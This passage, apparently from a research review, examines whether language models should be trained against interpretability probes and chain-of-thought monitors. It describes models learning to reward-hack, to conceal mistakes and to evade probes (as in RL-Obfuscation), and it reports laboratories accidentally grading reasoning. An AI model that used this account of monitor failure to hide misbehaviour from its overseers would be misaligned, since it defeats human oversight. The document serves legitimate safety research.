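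Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift in these experiments, and Drori and colleagues found that output training can make written reasoning less informative. Together, these results show that training only on outputs doesn't guarantee reliable tools. However, an attached score in Fel and colleagues' number puzzle damaged the original probe far more than a detached one did, so the results don't show that internal penalties are harmless.

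Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a probe penalty worked when the penalty and the KL term were both strong enough. Under those conditions, all four models they studied became honest and passed as many tests as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. As in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the KL term helped because the starting models were honest.

### Nanda's defence of the research

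In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues for researching these methods. He doesn't know whether using them on frontier models would be good on balance, but he thinks they could help a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out. Some things a developer cares about may be much easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

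Nanda also accuses critics of holding training on internals to a higher standard of proof than other methods. All training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow stand-ins based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Bronson Schoen, replying to the post, thinks the need to keep a detector out of training is such a reason. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but one who trains on the activations and then sees no bad behaviour may only have hidden it, and has nothing else to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools. Training might break linear probes but leave nonlinear ones intact, or break a probe for one concept but not for another.

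The experiments support Nanda's answer when auditors can name the penalised concept, because refitted probes usually recovered it. Schoen's worry still applies to a failure nobody has thought of, because auditors can't refit a probe for it.

Nanda's positive argument is that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. An intervention has to be very robust if evading it is the only way for a model to earn its reward. If the model can also earn the reward in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to make evasion harder than behaving well. This agrees with the earlier finding that models cheat less when they can solve more of the problems honestly.

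He is more worried about penalties that regularly refit their probe, because they might produce a model that no probe can read. The evidence is mixed. Very frequent refitting led a toy network to represent a concept nonlinearly, but linear probes still worked on the language models that Fel and colleagues trained this way. According to the July review, refitting also made little difference to honesty in the experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues.

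Schoen's second objection is about incentives. He expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thinks adoption is unlikely soon because a frontier laboratory's training software is difficult to change. When a commenter questioned this, he conceded that a detached probe score would be only "fairly annoying" to add. According to a later reply, the work would take a few days at most, so this difficulty offers limited protection against adoption.

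Nanda has a professional interest in the answer, having co-authored the comparison by Wong and colleagues and one of the methods described below. But that comparison reported many failures, which is some evidence that the interest has not distorted the results.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version of training on internals is almost certainly a very bad idea for present language models (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). He defends the approach for a different architecture, which he bases on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, even though they can't see it. Byrnes infers that something in the brain reads beliefs and turns them into reward, yet people don't simply lose the ability to represent suffering.

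He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. As a simplified model, let

z = f(x)

V = w · z

where f is the belief system, z is its representation of a situation or plan, and V is how desirable the plan seems. Training improves f only by making its predictions more accurate. The reward, which can include a probe's score on z, changes only w. No gradient runs from the reward to the representation that the probe reads, so the reward can't directly teach the system to represent deception in a less detectable way.

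About a week after publishing, Byrnes added a correction. In an example with invented values, the system already knows three plans: an honest one that earns 0.6 on average, a deceptive one that sets off the probe and earns −1, and a deceptive one that doesn't set it off and earns 1. The system will learn to prefer the undetected deception. The separation therefore keeps the reward from directly pushing the representations to evade the probe, but the system can still choose plans that the probe misjudges. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed, because the reward can't directly create a plan that the belief system doesn't already contain.

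Nobody knows how to build this separation into a language model, where the same weights serve prediction and choice. One commenter suggested using gradient routing to send updates from the probe only to weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist. A frozen reader partly achieves the separation, since no gradient reaches the activations it supplies, but it also stops learning, whereas Byrnes's belief system would keep improving. Byrnes says he has long advocated this line of research, and he presents it as worth studying without promising that it will work.

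### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* illustrates this with a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate speech. The model becomes better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To see what an example would teach, Goodfire takes the features of a sparse autoencoder and computes, for each one,

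effect = average over tokens of f × (d · g)

where f is how active the feature is, d is its direction and g is the gradient with respect to the activation. A developer, or a language model with a written list of principles, could then keep the change in arithmetic and reject the change in style.

The essay acknowledges that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to express the style. Goodfire therefore aims for methods that don't "fight backprop", meaning that they leave gradient descent an acceptable way to fit the data. The essay says that suitable algorithms exist but does not fully describe one. Its main evidence is the work on false claims with a frozen reader, where the probe still worked on the trained model. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a critical forum post, grants that choosing among parts of the gradient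 is structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but doubts whether that difference is decisive. The method can reject only what its features describe. If a feature labelled "polite phrasing" also carries some sycophancy, a developer who accepts the feature would accept the sycophancy too.

To address the problem of evidence, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Testing happens once before release, so it can use slower tools that need more compute, including automated agents that investigate a model's internals. This is a sensible use of the arithmetic above, but Goodfire acknowledges that the proposal is hypothetical for now. It also notes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the tools can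 be.

Goodfire has the clearest financial stake in this dispute. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire leaders. In July 2026 the company announced a private trial of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated the platform by reproducing Goodfire's method of using probes as rewards. Months earlier, Nanda had guessed that the most likely customers for such methods were companies that fine-tune open models. These companies may be less able than a frontier laboratory to check for hidden damage.

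### How much alignment for how much readability

A third position is that the argument against training on internals is correct in principle but does not settle how large the effect is. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's statement but argues that designs differ greatly in how much misalignment they remove for a given loss of readability. It ranks four designs from worst to best: a gradient through the probe, a detached score, a score from a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation.

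Its reasoning about detached scores is statistical. Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts and the probe catches 90% of the cheats. Of the roughly 18 attempts that escape a penalty, 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. This holds at the start of training if many honest attempts succeed. But if only one of the 16 honest attempts solves the problem, while every cheat earns full marks, the successful attempts that escape a penalty include one honest solution and an average of 1.6 cheats. Training then favours cheating from the start, even though the probe is just as accurate.

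Experiments fit this account, both when models could earn the reward honestly and when they could not. In *RL-Obfuscation*, which the July review also discusses, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe failed to flag, so no honest answer could score well. The models learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when the original and trained models processed the same text, so training had changed the activations themselves, even though no gradient flowed through the probe.

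Kaufmann and colleagues propose a similar rule for written reasoning. They classify a reward on the reasoning as aligned with the reward on outputs, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it, and find that conflicting rewards make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Their experiments did not test activations. If the rule also holds there, penalising signs of concealment would be dangerous when training an accounting assistant that loses reward whenever it admits a mistake. The penalty would be safer after the developer had changed the reward so that it no longer punished such admissions.

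Others would allow the method under certain conditions. The July review would allow training on any measure of alignment, provided that some measure uncorrelated with it remains for validation. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* would forbid any later training on capabilities, in case the model relearns the bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. It would also have developers run their evaluations on the version from before the internal training. This preserves the evidence from the evaluations, but they would not reflect any improvement from that training. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with companies' habit of updating models repeatedly.

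### Changing the activations during fine-tuning

Two methods from 2025 use internal directions in training without penalising a score. Both address cases where a model learns more from fine-tuning data than the developer intended. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In concept ablation fine-tuning, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) find directions for the unwanted concepts and project them out of the activations during training, as in iterative nullspace projection. They stop removing these directions after training. A simplified example shows why this can have a lasting effect. Let the tendency to write insecure code be a·n + b·u, where n is a narrow feature for this kind of code and u is a broad feature for malice. Both features are 1 on the training data, both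 weights start at 0, and the training target is 1. Ordinary training raises the weights equally, to a = b = 0.5. On an unrelated question, n is 0 but u may be 1, in which case the model has a malicious tendency of 0.5. If the developer sets u to 0 during training, b receives no gradient, so training ends with a = 1 and b = 0. Restoring u afterward then adds no malicious tendency, because its weight is 0.

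Casademunt and colleagues report that the method cut misaligned responses by a factor of ten without reducing performance on the fine-tuning task. Nanda, a co-author, says more cautiously that the approach "seems to somewhat work". The main risk is that, if the model can't fit the data well without the concept, training will rebuild it in a direction the projection doesn't cover, as in the experiments with repeated erasure.

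Preventative steering, described in *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), does the opposite by adding a trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The direction for a trait such as malice, sycophancy or making things up is found by comparing activations when a model does and does not display it. If fitting the data requires a shift of 1 along the direction and the added vector supplies all of it, the weights don't need to produce any shift. If the vector supplies only 0.6, the weights learn the other 0.4. If it supplies 1.5, they learn a shift of −0.5, which may push the model too far the other way.

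Chen and colleagues found that this limited the growth of all three traits during training on data that would otherwise have induced them, and preserved general ability better than suppressing the traits after training. In Fel and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, a method of this kind did better than filtering the data but not as well as their gradient × input penalty.

Neither method rewards a low probe score, so neither directly trains the model to evade the probe. The probe could still become unreliable. For instance, later layers might learn to ignore the trait direction because it is constantly present, and the probe would then measure something that no longer affects behaviour. The developer also has to identify the trait beforehand.

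The methods were designed to stop a model from acquiring a disposition, and they would have very different effects on a disposition it already has. Suppose the accounting assistant conceals its mistakes when a direction in its activations indicates that nobody will keep the logs. Removing that direction while training on honest reports would prevent training from correcting the weights responsible, so the concealment would return once the direction was restored. Adding the direction during the same training would force those weights to change, much as latent adversarial training does.

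### What the laboratories say they do

The companies' published rules mostly cover written reasoning. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that supply rewards. This practice does not prevent all training on reasoning. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, the grader in the reinforcement learning stage does not see the reasoning, but an earlier stage fine-tunes the model directly on examples of reasoning about safety rules.

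OpenAI has also broken the practice by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the company built a system to detect such mistakes, found them in earlier training runs, and concluded that they were unlikely to have done much harm to monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports more generally that reinforcement learning at current scales does not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI now publishes monitorability results in the system cards that accompany new models, and it has released much of the test suite so that other developers can do the same.

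Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6. The accidents suggest that a rule against training on a signal needs automatic checks to enforce it, and the same would be true of a rule against training on activations.

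Neither company appears to have published an equivalent commitment to keep activations out of its training signals, or to have said that it uses them there. Google DeepMind does not seem to have done either. The closest thing is Nanda's personal comment that he would be very surprised to see internals used in frontier training soon.

The companies are more open about reading activations for other purposes. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* points out that Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk used no interpretability. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed three kinds of interpretability tool among its alignment assessment methods, though it called their use experimental. One kind was activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

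OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, announced stronger monitoring at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring includes classifiers that read activations, and that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

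Nanda argued in February that interpretability was not yet so important to auditing that losing it would settle the dispute. OpenAI now uses activation classifiers in a system that can stop a process, which weakens that argument. If a company also trained against those classifiers, or closely related ones, it would risk disabling a safeguard it already relies on.
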